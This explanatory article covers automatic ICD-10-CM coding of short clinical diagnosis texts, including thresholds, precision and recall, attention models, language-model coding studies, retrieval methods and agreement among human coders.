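# Automatic ICD coding of free-text diagnoses as decision support: reliability, thresholds, and precision against recall

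## What ICD coding is and what a coding classifier decides

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is a catalogue of diseases, injuries, symptoms and other reasons for seeing a doctor, each with a short code of letters and digits. The World Health Organization maintains it, and countries adapt it to their own needs. The United States uses ICD-10-CM (Clinical Modification), a more detailed version of the tenth revision, ICD-10. ICD coding means reading what a clinician wrote about a patient and recording the codes that match. One doctor may write "high blood pressure", another may write "HTN", and a third may misspell "hypertension". All three entries get the same code, so a computer can count the diagnosis, compare it across hospitals and attach a price to it.

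The most immediate use of ICD codes is to set payment. In US hospitals, the codes for a stay determine its Diagnosis Related Group, a class of cases with a payment rate that reflects the average resources such patients need (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows*, 2025). Health authorities also use the codes to count illness and death, and researchers use them to find patients for clinical trials.

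### How a code is built

An ICD-10-CM code has three to seven characters, and each further character narrows the diagnosis. E11.22 is the code for type 2 diabetes with diabetic chronic kidney disease. The letter E places it in the chapter on endocrine, nutritional and metabolic diseases (E00 to E89). The first three characters, E11, form the category, type 2 diabetes. The fourth character narrows this to diabetes with a kidney complication, and the fifth specifies chronic kidney disease. I10, high blood pressure without a known underlying cause, has no subdivisions, so its three characters are a complete code. Some fracture codes need all seven characters, and the seventh distinguishes a patient in active treatment from one whose bone is healing.

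The current rules are in the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), which the US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) and National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) put into force on 1 October 2026. US law requires coders to follow them. Hospitals may report only complete codes, so E11 or E11.2 alone is invalid. Coders must also be exactly as specific as the record allows.

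HCC Buddy's *FY2027 ICD-10-CM*, a comparison of the official files, counts 74,879 billable codes in the current edition. The list changes every year. The October 2026 update added 190 codes and removed 30, according to the American Osteopathic Association. A classifier trained on older records has seen no examples of the new codes.

Researchers have often reduced the number of codes a classifier can choose from. In *Towards Automated ICD Coding Using Deep Learning*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2017) kept only the 50 most frequent of the 6,984 codes in their data, because most of the others were too rare to learn from. Such a system can never suggest a code outside its 50. Gan and colleagues found that every hospital stay in MIMIC-III, the public collection of US hospital records that Shi's team had used, had at least one code outside the top 50.

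### Who assigns the codes

In US hospitals, the attending doctor writes a summary when the patient leaves, and trained clinical coders assign codes from the record. British hospitals also employ specialist coders. In Scandinavia, junior doctors and medical secretaries often do the coding. In many outpatient clinics, the physician who saw the patient also picks the codes. Cheng Hsin General Hospital in Taipei works this way, and its coders only spot-check the doctors' choices afterwards. Schlegel, Kashyap and colleagues (2023) studied more than seven million of the hospital's outpatient notes in *Automated Clinical Coding for Outpatient Departments*.

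What the text contains depends on who codes it. A summary for a separate coder has to include everything the coder needs, but a doctor who also enters the code can leave details out of the text. Schlegel and colleagues give the example of a note that mentions leg pain without saying which leg, next to the code M79.662, pain in the left lower leg. A classifier that reads the note can at best guess the side from how common each code is or from that doctor's habits.

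### Short entries and whole records

Input length varies widely. The Taipei notes average 712 characters and 2.85 codes, while the discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV, a later release of the same US collection, average about 10,100 characters and 16 codes. A diagnosis text, the few words in which a clinician records a diagnosis, is shorter than either. Shi and colleagues worked on such texts. They kept only the diagnosis lines from discharge summaries, which left 59,302 short descriptions for 11,523 admissions, or about five per admission.

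A short diagnosis text gives the classifier less irrelevant material, but also less evidence. In *Automatic multilabel detection of ICD10 codes in Dutch cardiology discharge letters*, Sammani, Bagheri and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 5,548 letters and got better results from the complete letter than from its closing summary paragraph alone. In the official US rules, CMS and NCHS likewise tell coders to review the entire record. A system given only the diagnosis text may code that text perfectly but miss other information about the patient.

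A designer also has to decide how many codes the system may return. Diagnoses and codes do not always match one to one, as Shi and colleagues point out, although some early systems picked one code per diagnosis. Two related diagnoses may share a single combination code, and a doctor may write two conditions on one line that needs two codes. Inexperienced coders often give each diagnosis its own code where a combination code exists, an error known as unbundling. Most research systems therefore treat coding as a multi-label task, with a separate yes-or-no decision for every code on the list. This produces an unordered set of codes, whereas human coders also have to put the codes in the right sequence. Gan and colleagues note that many evaluations leave out this step.

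### An example: "NSTEMI, DM2 w CKD, HTN"

Suppose a doctor enters the diagnosis text "NSTEMI, DM2 w CKD, HTN". NSTEMI is a non-ST-elevation myocardial infarction, a heart attack without one characteristic change in the electrocardiogram. DM2 is type 2 diabetes, CKD is chronic kidney disease, and HTN is hypertension, or high blood pressure. These three phrases need four ICD-10-CM codes.

| Code | Meaning | Words that call for it |
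|---|---|---|
| I21.4 | Non-ST-elevation myocardial infarction | NSTEMI |
| E11.22 | Type 2 diabetes with diabetic chronic kidney disease | DM2, CKD |
| I12.9 | Hypertensive chronic kidney disease, stage 1 to 4 or unspecified | HTN, CKD |
| N18.9 | Chronic kidney disease, stage unspecified | CKD |

When a patient has both hypertension and chronic kidney disease, a coder following the CMS and NCHS rules presumes that the two are causally related, even if the doctor never connected them. Only a clear statement that they are unrelated overrides this presumption. The coder assigns the pair to category I12, hypertensive chronic kidney disease, and adds a code from category N18 for the stage of the kidney disease. I10, the obvious code for "HTN", is wrong here because I12.9 already includes the hypertension.

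Without the kidney disease, I10 would be correct. Hughes (2018), in *ICD-10 Coding for Hypertension and Diabetes*, advises I10 plus an E11 code for a patient with only hypertension and diabetes, because coders may not assume the two are linked. Adding CKD to "DM2, HTN" to make "DM2 w CKD, HTN" therefore changes the hypertension code from I10 to I12.9, even though CKD and HTN are in separate phrases.

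The kidney disease in this entry has two presumed causes, diabetes and hypertension, and two worked answers for professional coders code for both. Shaughnessy's *Learn How to Code Diabetic CKD and Hypertensive CKD* covers a patient with all three conditions and stage 3a kidney disease. The *Q&A* from ACDIS, an association of documentation specialists, covers one with stage 2. Both assign E11.22, I12.9 and an N18 code for the stage. (Shaughnessy assigns N18.31 for stage 3a but then prints N18.9 in the line on sequence, apparently by mistake.) The entry here gives no stage, so its N18 code is N18.9. Veroscribe's copy of the current code list includes N18.9 among the codes that may accompany I12.9.

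Hypertension also combines with heart disease, and a patient with hypertension, heart disease and kidney disease gets a code from category I13 instead of I12. The heart conditions that CMS and NCHS list for this rule are heart failure and certain conditions from category I51. An infarction is a heart disease, but I21.4 is not on that list, so I12.9 remains correct. If the doctor had added "heart failure", the code would come from I13.

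This coding is correct for the entry as written. If a doctor had recorded stage 3a elsewhere in the record, N18.31 would replace N18.9. If the infarction were type 2, in which the heart muscle needs more oxygen than it receives, the right code would be I21.A1. Long-term insulin treatment would add a fifth code, Z79.4. A classifier that receives only the entry has none of this information.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

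A classifier gives each code on its list a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means that the text more strongly indicates that code. The system suggests or assigns every code that scores above a set threshold. Researchers evaluate the result by comparing it with reference codes, which they treat as correct. These are usually codes that a person assigned in routine work, and they contain errors too. In the example, the reference codes are the four in the table above.

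Suppose a classifier gives the entry the following scores, invented for illustration, and the threshold is 0.5. All other codes score close to zero.

| Code | Score | Suggested? | Reference code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I21.4 | 0.97 | yes | yes |
| E11.22 | 0.91 | yes | yes |
| I10 | 0.74 | yes | no |
| N18.9 | 0.62 | yes | yes |
| I12.9 | 0.41 | no | yes |
| E11.9 (type 2 diabetes without complications) | 0.33 | no | no |

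The mistake over I10 is plausible. Sammani and colleagues found that "hypertensie", the abbreviation "ht" and the names of blood-pressure drugs raised their Dutch model's score for I10. A model that relies on such words will favour I10 here unless it has also learned that kidney disease counts against that code.

Precision is the share of suggested codes that are correct. The list has four codes and three are correct, so precision is 3/4, or 0.75. Recall is the share of correct codes that the system suggested. Three of the four reference codes are on the list, so recall is also 0.75. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

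F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This again gives 0.75. The numbers are equal only because the list is as long as the reference set. If the classifier had given I10 a low score and changed nothing else, the list would hold three codes, all correct. Precision would rise to 1, recall would stay at 0.75 and F1 would be 0.86.

Moving the threshold changes the figures even though the model stays the same. At 0.3 the system suggests all six codes in the table. Recall is now 1, precision falls to 4/6, or 0.67, and F1 is 0.80. The longer list also contradicts itself, with diabetes both with and without complications, and plain hypertension next to hypertensive kidney disease. This can happen because the system decides on each code separately.

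At a threshold of 0.5, the system made one mistake, listing I10 for the hypertension instead of I12.9. This counts as two errors, because the wrong code lowers precision and the missing code lowers recall. A coder would correct both in one step. Other measures of accuracy treat such cases differently.

Researchers choose the threshold. Shi and colleagues set theirs at the value that gave the best F1 on a separate set of admissions. Many later studies used 0.5, and Gan and colleagues object that this choice was not justified.

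### What happens to the scores

A hospital can use the same scores in two ways. In pre-selection, the system offers a short list of candidate codes and a person decides which to record. This does not require a threshold, since the system can show a fixed number of codes ranked by score. Schlegel and colleagues evaluated their models on the top five codes, a number they took from research on how much people can hold in working memory. In the example, the top five are I21.4, E11.22, I10, N18.9 and I12.9. This list includes all four correct codes, and the coder has to recognise that I10 does not belong.

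In autonomous coding, no person checks the system's codes before they are used, so a threshold or similar rule has to decide every code. With the scores above and a threshold of 0.5, the patient's record would go to billing and into the statistics with I10 but without I12.9. Autonomous coding is already on the market. Gan and colleagues give the example of CodeAssist, a 3M product that many hospitals use.

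A hospital can also combine the two, using the scores to decide which records a person reviews. Schlegel and colleagues tested a version of this on the Taipei notes. They looked for notes where the model's confidence was high enough to accept its codes without review, and left the rest to the doctors.

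## From noisy diagnosis text to a score for each code

A coding classifier has to turn an entry such as "NSTEMI, DM2 w CKD, HTN" into a score for each code on its list. Shi and colleagues point out that doctors tend to write diagnoses in short phrases full of abbreviations and typing errors, while the official code descriptions are formal and precise. The classifier has to learn which phrases in the two styles refer to the same disease.

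### Kinds of noise

Most examples below come from Shi's US diagnosis lines or from German-language entries that Kreuzthaler, Pfeifer and colleagues took from an Austrian hospital group for *Secondary Use of Clinical Problem List Entries* (2023).

| Kind of noise | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Abbreviation with several meanings | "LAD" | A coronary artery (left anterior descending) or swollen lymph nodes (lymphadenopathy) |
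| Misspelling | "Pnuemonia", "Diab. mellitust" | No dictionary lists these words |
| Cut-off phrase | "Kononare Herzkrankh." | Short for *koronare Herzkrankheit*, coronary heart disease, with a typing error as well |
| Two conditions in one entry | "Pulmonary hypertension / congestive heart failure" | One line needs two codes |
| Ruled-out diagnosis | "Sepsis ruled out" | The text names a disease the patient does not have |
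| Detail never written down | "Carpal tunnel syndrome" | The code depends on the side, and the text gives none |

Misspelled and shortened words usually keep enough letters for a model to recognise them, but interpreting an abbreviation requires context. One Austrian entry ends with "DES in LAD", which means a drug-eluting stent in the left anterior descending artery. The mention of a stent shows that "LAD" refers to the artery. An entry that consisted only of "LAD" would be ambiguous.

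Missing detail, like the unstated side in the Taipei note about leg pain, is a harder problem. ICD-10-CM has four codes for carpal tunnel syndrome: G56.01 for the right arm, G56.02 for the left, G56.03 for both and G56.00 for an unspecified side. A system given only the words "carpal tunnel syndrome" can return G56.00, pick a side without evidence, or prompt the user for the side.

*Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) explores software that asks the clinician about details such as side, severity or stage. In the tests, a language model takes the clinician's place. It has access to the original text and the diagnoses that the hospital billed, and a filter removes anything shaped like a code from its answers. This is a favourable test, because a model that can see the billed diagnoses can supply details that a real clinician may not remember or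 have time to look up.

### The Austrian problem lists

A problem list is a running list of a patient's conditions. The Austrian hospital group's software stores each entry in a field of at most 50 characters, next to an ICD-10 code that a person assigned. Official descriptions are often longer, so users usually overwrite them with their own compact phrases. The entries later fill the diagnosis section of the discharge summary.

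Kreuzthaler and colleagues had about 1.9 million distinct entries and set aside a tenth for testing. They kept the 100 most common three-character codes, which covered about half of all the codes assigned. Some of these codes were far more common than others, so they repeated training examples of the rarer ones until each code had about 60,000, for a total of six million. They left the proportions of the codes unchanged in the test set of 92,832 entries.

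They compared three networks, which differ in how they divide up the text:

- **fastText** represents a word by the word itself and by the fragments it contains. "Mellitust" shares most of its fragments with "mellitus", so the typing error does little harm. Its macro-F1 was 0.83.
- **A character-level LSTM** (long short-term memory network) takes in one character at a time and updates an internal state after each. It has no built-in notion of a word. Its macro-F1 was 0.84.
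- **RoBERTa**, a transformer, represents each piece of text in the light of all the others. The researchers first trained it on the language of the entries and then on the codes. Its macro-F1 was 0.88.

F1 varied more between codes than between networks. RoBERTa's F1 was 0.99 for P07 (disorders of short gestation and low birth weight) but 0.41 for Z03 (observation for a suspected disease). It was 0.61 for E10 (type 1 diabetes) and 0.47 for E14 (unspecified diabetes).

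To see why the diabetes codes were difficult, Kreuzthaler and colleagues fed the entry "Diab. mellitust Typ 2, HbA1c: 43mmol/mol" to the LSTM and recorded its output after every character. The value for E11, type 2 diabetes, rose sharply at the digit 2. The values for E10 and E14 stayed noticeably above zero, although the text rules both out. They attribute this to inconsistent manual coding, because if people have given similar entries different codes, the network learns to spread its output across those codes.

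These results are good for such short text, but the task left out both the less common codes, which make up the other half of the data, and the later characters, which record complications, stage or side.

### Label-wise attention, step by step

An entry with several diagnoses needs a design that can return several codes. A common one is label-wise attention, where each label is a code, which Mullenbach and colleagues introduced to ICD coding in 2018. Nuzumlalı, Li and colleagues set out the mathematics compactly in *Deep Label-Wise Attentive Temporal Convolutional Networks Improve Medical Coding* (2026), which reports work they did in 2019.

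The software cuts the text into pieces, which may be words, parts of words or characters. A neural network called the encoder turns each piece into a vector (h₁, h₂ and so on), which is a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. The encoder also uses information from neighbouring pieces, so the vector for "HTN" can depend on whether "CKD" is nearby.

Shi's team built word vectors from characters, and the nearest neighbours of "Pneumonia" were the misspellings "Penumonia" and "Pnuemonia". With ordinary word vectors, which treat each spelling as a separate item, the nearest neighbours of "pnuemonia" were "10%" and "76". However, the character model also put "Coronary" near "Rotary", which is spelled similarly but has an unrelated meaning. The character model's F1 was modestly higher, at 0.532, compared with 0.528 for word vectors trained beforehand on medical papers and 0.508 for word vectors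 trained from scratch.

**Each code weights the pieces.** Every code has its own vector u, which the network learns in training. The dot product u · hₙ is large when piece n matters for that code. A softmax function turns these products into positive weights that add up to 1:

aₙ = exp(u · hₙ) / Σₘ exp(u · hₘ)

Suppose the code I12.9, hypertensive chronic kidney disease, has dot products of 0 for "NSTEMI", 0 for "DM2", 2 for "CKD" and 2 for "HTN". (These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the "w".) The exponentials are 1, 1, 7.39 and 7.39, which gives weights of 0.06, 0.06, 0.44 and 0.44. The two phrases relevant to the code therefore get 0.88 of the total weight, even though they are in different parts of the entry.

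**The weighted sum becomes a score.** The network adds up the piece vectors in proportion to their weights:

v = Σₙ aₙhₙ

The result is a summary of the text made for this one code. A second learned vector w and a constant b, also specific to the code, reduce it to a single raw score s, and a sigmoid function squeezes that into the range from 0 to 1:

s = w · v + b

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

A raw score of 0 gives p = 0.5. If I12.9 has a raw score of −0.36, p is 0.41, the score it had in the earlier example.

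**Training adjusts all these numbers.** For each code, let y be 1 if it is among the reference codes and 0 if it is not. The loss is the binary cross-entropy, summed over all codes on the list:

Loss = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Only one of the two terms counts for any given code. I21.4, a reference code with a score of 0.97, adds 0.03 to the loss. I12.9, a reference code with a score of 0.41, adds 0.89. I10, which is wrong here but scores 0.74, adds 1.35. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the encoder and to every u, w and b to reduce the loss. In this case the changes would mainly lower the score for I10 and raise the score for I12.9. After enough entries with both "HTN" and "CKD", the network can learn the rule about hypertension and kidney disease without anyone programming it.

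Shi and colleagues used a related mechanism in 2017. Their pieces were whole diagnosis lines, and a second network produced each code's vector from its official title. The attention step raised F1 to 0.532, from 0.471 with a plain linear classifier in its place. When each code could use only its single best-matching line, F1 was 0.480. Even the best figure is low for a list of 50 codes, probably in part because hospital coders had assigned the codes from the full record, while the model received only the diagnosis lines.

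The weights also give a rough view of what the model used. When scoring one premature baby's record for the code for observation for a suspected infection, the model put a weight of 0.56 on the right line, "Sepsis ruled out". But for the oesophageal reflux code, it put 0.52 on that same line, although none of the baby's five diagnosis lines mentions reflux. The weights have to add up to 1 even when no part of the text is relevant, so a high weight is not evidence for a code, and the model can reject a code only through the final score.

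The design is weakest on rare codes, because the model learns each code's vectors from that code's own examples. One remedy is to penalize the model more for missing a rare code. Ortega, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, did this by multiplying the first term of the loss by a factor that grew with a code's rarity. They used 79,048 Spanish free-text diagnoses that a panel of experts had assigned to 85 codes. Their best model, a fine-tuned transformer with a separate sigmoid output for each code, had a micro-F1 of 0.866, though rare conditions remained difficult.

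Such a factor also changes what a score means. With a factor of 9, the loss is lowest when a code that is correct for 10% of similar texts gets a score of 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 would then let through many more doubtful codes than under the ordinary loss.

### Softmax and sigmoid scores

The sigmoid treats each code separately. A classifier that picks exactly one code per entry usually applies a softmax to the raw scores of all the codes instead:

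q = exp(s) / Σ exp(s of every code on the list)

These values add up to 1, so one code's value can rise only if others fall. Suppose an entry reads "Pulmonary hypertension / congestive heart failure" and the two correct codes both have a raw score of 3, with all others far below. The sigmoid gives each of them 0.95, but the softmax gives each just under 0.5, so at a threshold of 0.5 the system would suggest neither, despite strong evidence for both. At most one code can exceed 0.5 under softmax. If the four codes of the heart attack entry had equal scores, each would get at most 0.25.

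The opposite problem arises when the correct code is not on the list. For example, one of 100 codes might have a raw score of −4 and the rest −10, though none of them fits the text. The sigmoid gives the highest-scoring code 0.02, but the softmax gives it 0.80 because the other codes score so much lower. A softmax threshold therefore tests how far a code is ahead of the others, whereas a sigmoid threshold tests the evidence for that code alone.

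Competition between codes is useful when they exclude one another. Shi and colleagues mention two ICD-9 codes for hypertensive kidney disease, one for stages 1 to 4 or an unspecified stage and one for stage 5 or end-stage disease. A patient cannot have both, but both codes can pass the threshold with sigmoid scores. A designer can add a rule against such pairs, or use softmax within each group of exclusive codes and sigmoid between groups.

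Both functions keep the raw scores in the same order, so a ranked list of the top five codes for an entry is the same with either. The choice of function matters when a threshold is used to select codes.

### Language models that write codes

A large language model can write codes as text instead of choosing them from a fixed list. In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (2024), Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues tested the simplest version of this task by giving each model the official description of a code and asking for the code. GPT-4, the best of the models they tried in December 2023, got 33.9% of 15,950 ICD-10-CM codes exactly right, while Llama 2 got 1.5%.

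Of GPT-4's wrong answers, 18.5% were codes that do not exist, 12.7% were real codes too general for billing, and the remaining two thirds or so were valid codes for something else. The mistakes tended to start after the third character, so the models often got the category right but the details wrong. Soroush and colleagues suspect this is because of how language models divide text into tokens, the short segments they read and write. A tokenizer splits a code without regard to its structure, which hides that structure from the model.

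The 33.9% figure exaggerates the problem for everyday use because it counts a code the hospital used twice a year as much as one it used thousands of times. In a sample of 200 codes weighted by how often they occurred, GPT-4 was right 75.5% of the time.

*Assessing Large Language Models for Clinical Coding in Hand Surgery* (*Journal of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons*, August 2026) is more recent and reports an even lower figure. It tested ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4.0 and Gemini on 90 hand-surgery charts. The models got 91.5% of the procedure codes right but only 23.9% of the ICD-10 codes, according to HCC Buddy's summary, *In a coding study, AI hit 91.5% on CPT* (2026).

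The most common ICD-10 error was a missing or wrong side, such as G56.00 for a patient whose note says the right hand. A prompt that stressed left and right improved accuracy, apparently to 40%. The models often failed to use a side that was stated in the text, which is a different error from guessing one that nobody recorded. The study is new but tested older models, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

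In *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation*, Kopanichuk, Kartashev and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6-Sol 1,511 short, noisy Russian diagnoses with no list of codes and no examples. It predicted the correct three-character category for 81.0% of them. The test did not cover the later characters, where GPT-4 had made errors. Still, a general-purpose model with no special training beat their own classifier, which was trained on 8,552 labelled entries and reached 74.3%.

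Training a language model on coded records also improves its coding. In *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues used small open models of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters to code MIMIC-IV discharge summaries with the dataset's full set of codes. With prompting alone, the best micro-F1 was 0.03. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the reference codes for each summary, raised the larger model's score to 0.52. Reinforcement learning, with the F1 of each answer as the reward, raised it further to 0.59.

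The strongest classifier in the comparison, a transformer called PLM-ICD, was still slightly ahead at 0.60. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the difference in method. A classifier scores every code on its list, while a language model has to generate each code itself and can easily leave out rare ones.

### Looking up descriptions first

A model that tends to garble codes can work with descriptions instead, and a lookup table can then convert each description to its code. The simplest method uses an embedding model rather than a language model that generates text. The embedding model turns the diagnosis text and every official description into vectors, and the system picks the description whose vector is closest in direction to the diagnosis vector.

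In *Mapping Free-Text Emergency Department Diagnoses to ICD-10 Codes*, Hartka, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tried this on 90 emergency diagnoses from Scotland. The software found the right three-character category for 83% and the right full code for 68%. Three physicians who coded the same entries scored 88–90% on categories and 76–79% on full codes. The reference codes came from those physicians' own answers, with a fourth reviewer settling disagreements, which somewhat favours the physicians. With only 90 entries, each percentage for the software has a margin of error of eight to ten points. The physicians' scores still show that a short diagnosis often does not determine a full code, even for a doctor.

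A language model can improve on the nearest match by choosing among several candidate codes. In *Enhancing the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Medical Coding*, Kwan, Chen and Cheung retrieved 15 candidates for each condition and had GPT-3.5 pick one. It was right every time, compared with 6% of the time without the candidates. Each condition was a single term without the noise of a real entry, so the perfect score mainly shows that GPT-3.5 could recognise correct codes that it rarely produced from memory.

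Researchers at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York tested a fuller version on real notes. Klang, Tessler and colleagues published it in September 2025 as *Assessing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Medical Coding*, and Mount Sinai's *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes* describes the procedure:

1. The model reads a physician's note and writes a diagnosis in plain language, without a code.
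2. A search finds the ten most similar ICD descriptions in a database of more than a million hospital records, along with how often each diagnosis occurred.
3. The model chooses the best description from these, and with it the code.

The team ran nine models on 500 emergency visits. Physicians and two separate AI systems judged the codes without knowing whether a person or a model had chosen them. Every model did better with the lookup than without it, and in many cases the judges preferred its codes to the physicians' codes. The test covered only the main diagnosis of patients who went home from the emergency department, which is a smaller task than coding all of an inpatient's conditions. Showing the model how common each diagnosis is should help with vague notes, but it may steer the model away from rare diseases.

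Retrieval limits accuracy because the model cannot choose a code that the search did not find. Kopanichuk and colleagues' classifier put the correct category among its top ten for 93% of entries. When a language model chose from those ten every time, accuracy was 80.4%, so most errors were wrong choices from a list that included the right answer. Their best system called the language model for only 32% of entries and reached 83.2% accuracy. This was a small lead over GPT-5.6-Sol alone, with 33 more correct entries out of 1,511.

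A lookup can also guard against invented detail. *KREL* (2026) retrieves ICD-10-CM descriptions and reranks them with a model instructed to keep detail documented in the record and penalise qualifiers the record does not support. For "carpal tunnel syndrome" with no side given, this instruction should favour G56.00, which leaves the side unspecified, over a code for the left or right.

### Working down the code hierarchy

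ICD-10-CM is a tree, and a model can find a code by starting at the top and working down. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) gives the path to M62.830, muscle spasm of the back. It runs from the musculoskeletal chapter (M00–M99) through disorders of muscles (M60–M63), other disorders of muscle (M62), other specified disorders (M62.8) and muscle spasm (M62.83). The siblings of M62.830, the codes directly under the same parent, differ from it in a single detail, such as the calf instead of the back, and are easy to confuse with it.

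Singh, Torres and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Constrained Policy Learning for Extreme Clinical Code Prediction*, trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to make this descent. The software shows the model the chapters, and the model selects every chapter that the text supports. The software then shows the subdivisions of those chapters, and so on for five to seven levels until only complete codes remain. The software rejects any choice it did not offer, so the model cannot invent a code. For "NSTEMI, DM2 w CKD, HTN", the model would have to enter three chapters: circulatory diseases for I21.4 and I12.9, endocrine diseases for E11.22, and genitourinary diseases for N18.9. It would choose between I10 and I12 when it reached the group of hypertensive diseases.

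On MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, the micro-F1 was 0.709 with 50 codes and 0.527 with 15,761. With the full code set, recall fell from 80% or slightly more for chapters to 49% for complete codes. The model never checks the codes below a branch it has skipped, so it cannot correct a mistake made near the top of the hierarchy. In one case it missed high cholesterol (E78.5) because it skipped the endocrine chapter. The note never mentioned cholesterol, so a careful reader would have skipped that chapter too.

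Singh and colleagues report that their method beat three classifiers that score every code, including PLM-ICD. That comparison is weaker than it looks because they trained the classifiers on only a few thousand summaries, too few for most of the 15,761 codes to have more than a handful of examples. PLM-ICD's micro-F1 was 0.196, whereas Wang's team got 0.60 by training the same design on far more of the MIMIC-IV data. Their code list was somewhat different, but hardly enough to explain such a gap. The descent seems to be a good choice when labelled records are scarce, but it is unclear whether it would beat classifiers trained on plenty of them.

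Codes can be arranged in a different tree from the official one, which separates some related codes. E11.22, I12.9 and N18.9 all concern kidney disease but begin with three different letters. *Beyond ICD Codes* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups codes by the meaning of their descriptions and gives each one a new identifier, so that related codes share their opening symbols. The language model learns to write these identifiers, and each translates back into exactly one ICD code. This also addresses the token problem that Soroush's team suspected, because the symbols now carry meaning from the start.

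### Confidence without a score per code

Unlike a classifier, a language model that writes a list of codes has no decision threshold to set, as Wang and colleagues note. It either writes a code or leaves it out. A hospital that wants to show only the safer codes, or send doubtful entries to a person, has to get a score for each code some other way.

One source of a code's score is the model's own token probabilities. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole code is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the model gives 0.90 to "I", then 0.50 to "12" and 0.95 to ".9", the probability of I12.9 is 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.95 ≈ 0.43. The same multiplication works when a model chooses a code by moving down the ICD hierarchy, with one factor per level.

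These probabilities need careful interpretation because the probability of the third code in a list depends on the two codes already written, and a code the model never generated has no probability. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the final code may look almost certain only because it already appears in the reasoning. A cleaner method is to ask the model a separate yes-or-no question about each code on a retrieved list and use the probability of "yes". This gives every candidate its own score, much like a sigmoid output, but requires more model calls.

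When a commercial service does not provide token probabilities, the hospital can run the same entry several times and count how often each code appears. If I12.9 appears in seven of ten answers, its score is 0.7. This works only if the model runs with some randomness. Singh and colleagues ran theirs with none, so every repeat would return the same list. Ten runs cost ten times as much as one, and a mistake that the model makes every time will get a score of 1.

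Asking the model how sure it is takes less work. In the study of automated queries, the stand-in clinician had to give each answer a confidence between 0 and 1. Such an instruction does not ensure that the number matches how often the answer is right.

A separate model can also learn to predict errors from past cases. Kopanichuk and colleagues trained a small model to predict, before each call to the language model, whether the call was likely to help with an entry, which limited the calls to 32%. A hospital could train the same kind of model to predict whether the final code is correct, if it has enough checked examples. Any of these numbers can be used to rank codes and set a threshold, but none can be treated as a probability until someone has compared it with actual results.

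## The human codes used as the correct answer

A single person often assigns the reference codes. If that person left out a diagnosis, a system that finds it loses precision. The value of any reported score therefore depends on how reliable the human codes are.

"Reliability" can mean that two coders give the same record the same codes (agreement), that a coder's codes match those of an expert or a panel (accuracy), or that a system gives the same codes to texts that mean the same thing, such as "HTN" and "high blood pressure" (consistency).

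Coders and systems can have one of these qualities without the others. Two coders who both use I10 for every patient with hypertension and kidney disease agree perfectly, but both are wrong. The neural network that Sammani and colleagues built for Dutch cardiology letters was accurate on most letters but not fully consistent. It recognised heart failure when a doctor described it at more length, but missed it in short letters that mentioned it only as "decomp cor" (cardiac decompensation).

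### Cohen's kappa

Two coders can agree often just because a code is rare and both of them usually leave it out. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of records on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each coder uses the code. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

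Suppose two coders decide whether I10 applies to each of 100 patients (the numbers are invented):

| | B assigns I10 | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A assigns I10 | 20 | 10 |
| A does not | 5 | 65 |

Coders A and B agree on 85 of 100 patients, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.85. Coder A uses the code for 30% of patients and coder B for 25%. By chance, both would assign it in 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of cases and both would leave it out in 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%, so the expected chance agreement, pₑ, is 0.60. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63.

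If each coder instead gives a rarer code to three of the 100 patients, and only one patient gets it from both, the coders still agree on 96 records, but kappa is only 0.31.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters much less when coders choose from thousands of codes, because they seldom pick the same one by chance. Stausberg and colleagues (2008) reported kappas of 0.27 and 0.42 for complete ICD-10 codes, where raw agreement was 29.2% and 46.8%.

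### How often coders agree

The largest comparison on short text comes from clinics for displaced people at the Mexico–US border. In *Leveraging Electronic Health Records in International Humanitarian Clinics for Population Health Research* (Draugelis, Hunnewell and colleagues, 2025), volunteer coders assigned ICD-10 codes to 8,460 notes with a median length of 14 words. Two coders coded each note independently. When both assigned a single code, the codes matched 62% of the time. When both assigned several, the sets were identical in 14% of notes, partly overlapped in 65% and had nothing in common in 22%. In almost a quarter of all notes, one coder assigned a single code and the other assigned several, so they could not match exactly. Overall, about 39% of notes received identical codes.

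Agreement was highest, at 75%, for notes of no more than one word, and fell to 14% for notes of 29 words or more. Coders often gave very short notes unspecific codes such as Z00, a general examination. Many of the matches therefore probably occurred because there was nothing to code, so the high agreement does not mean that very short notes are easy to code well.

Doctors do not necessarily agree with each other more than volunteers do. In *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients*, Misset, Nakache and colleagues (2008) took 100 records from French intensive-care units and sent each to two senior physicians elsewhere, who coded it without seeing the original codes. Both chose the treating physician's main diagnosis in 34% of cases, one did in 35%, and neither did in 31%. All three physicians agreed on only 18% of the codes that any of them used. The overall kappa was 0.26.

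Agreement also depended on the condition. Kappa between the two outside physicians was 0.82 for unspecified coma but 0.42 for acute respiratory failure. These patients often had several failing organs, and the outside physicians knew them only from a summary of two or three pages. Information missing from the summary may explain some of their disagreement with the treating physician, but the two outside physicians also disagreed with each other after reading the same pages.

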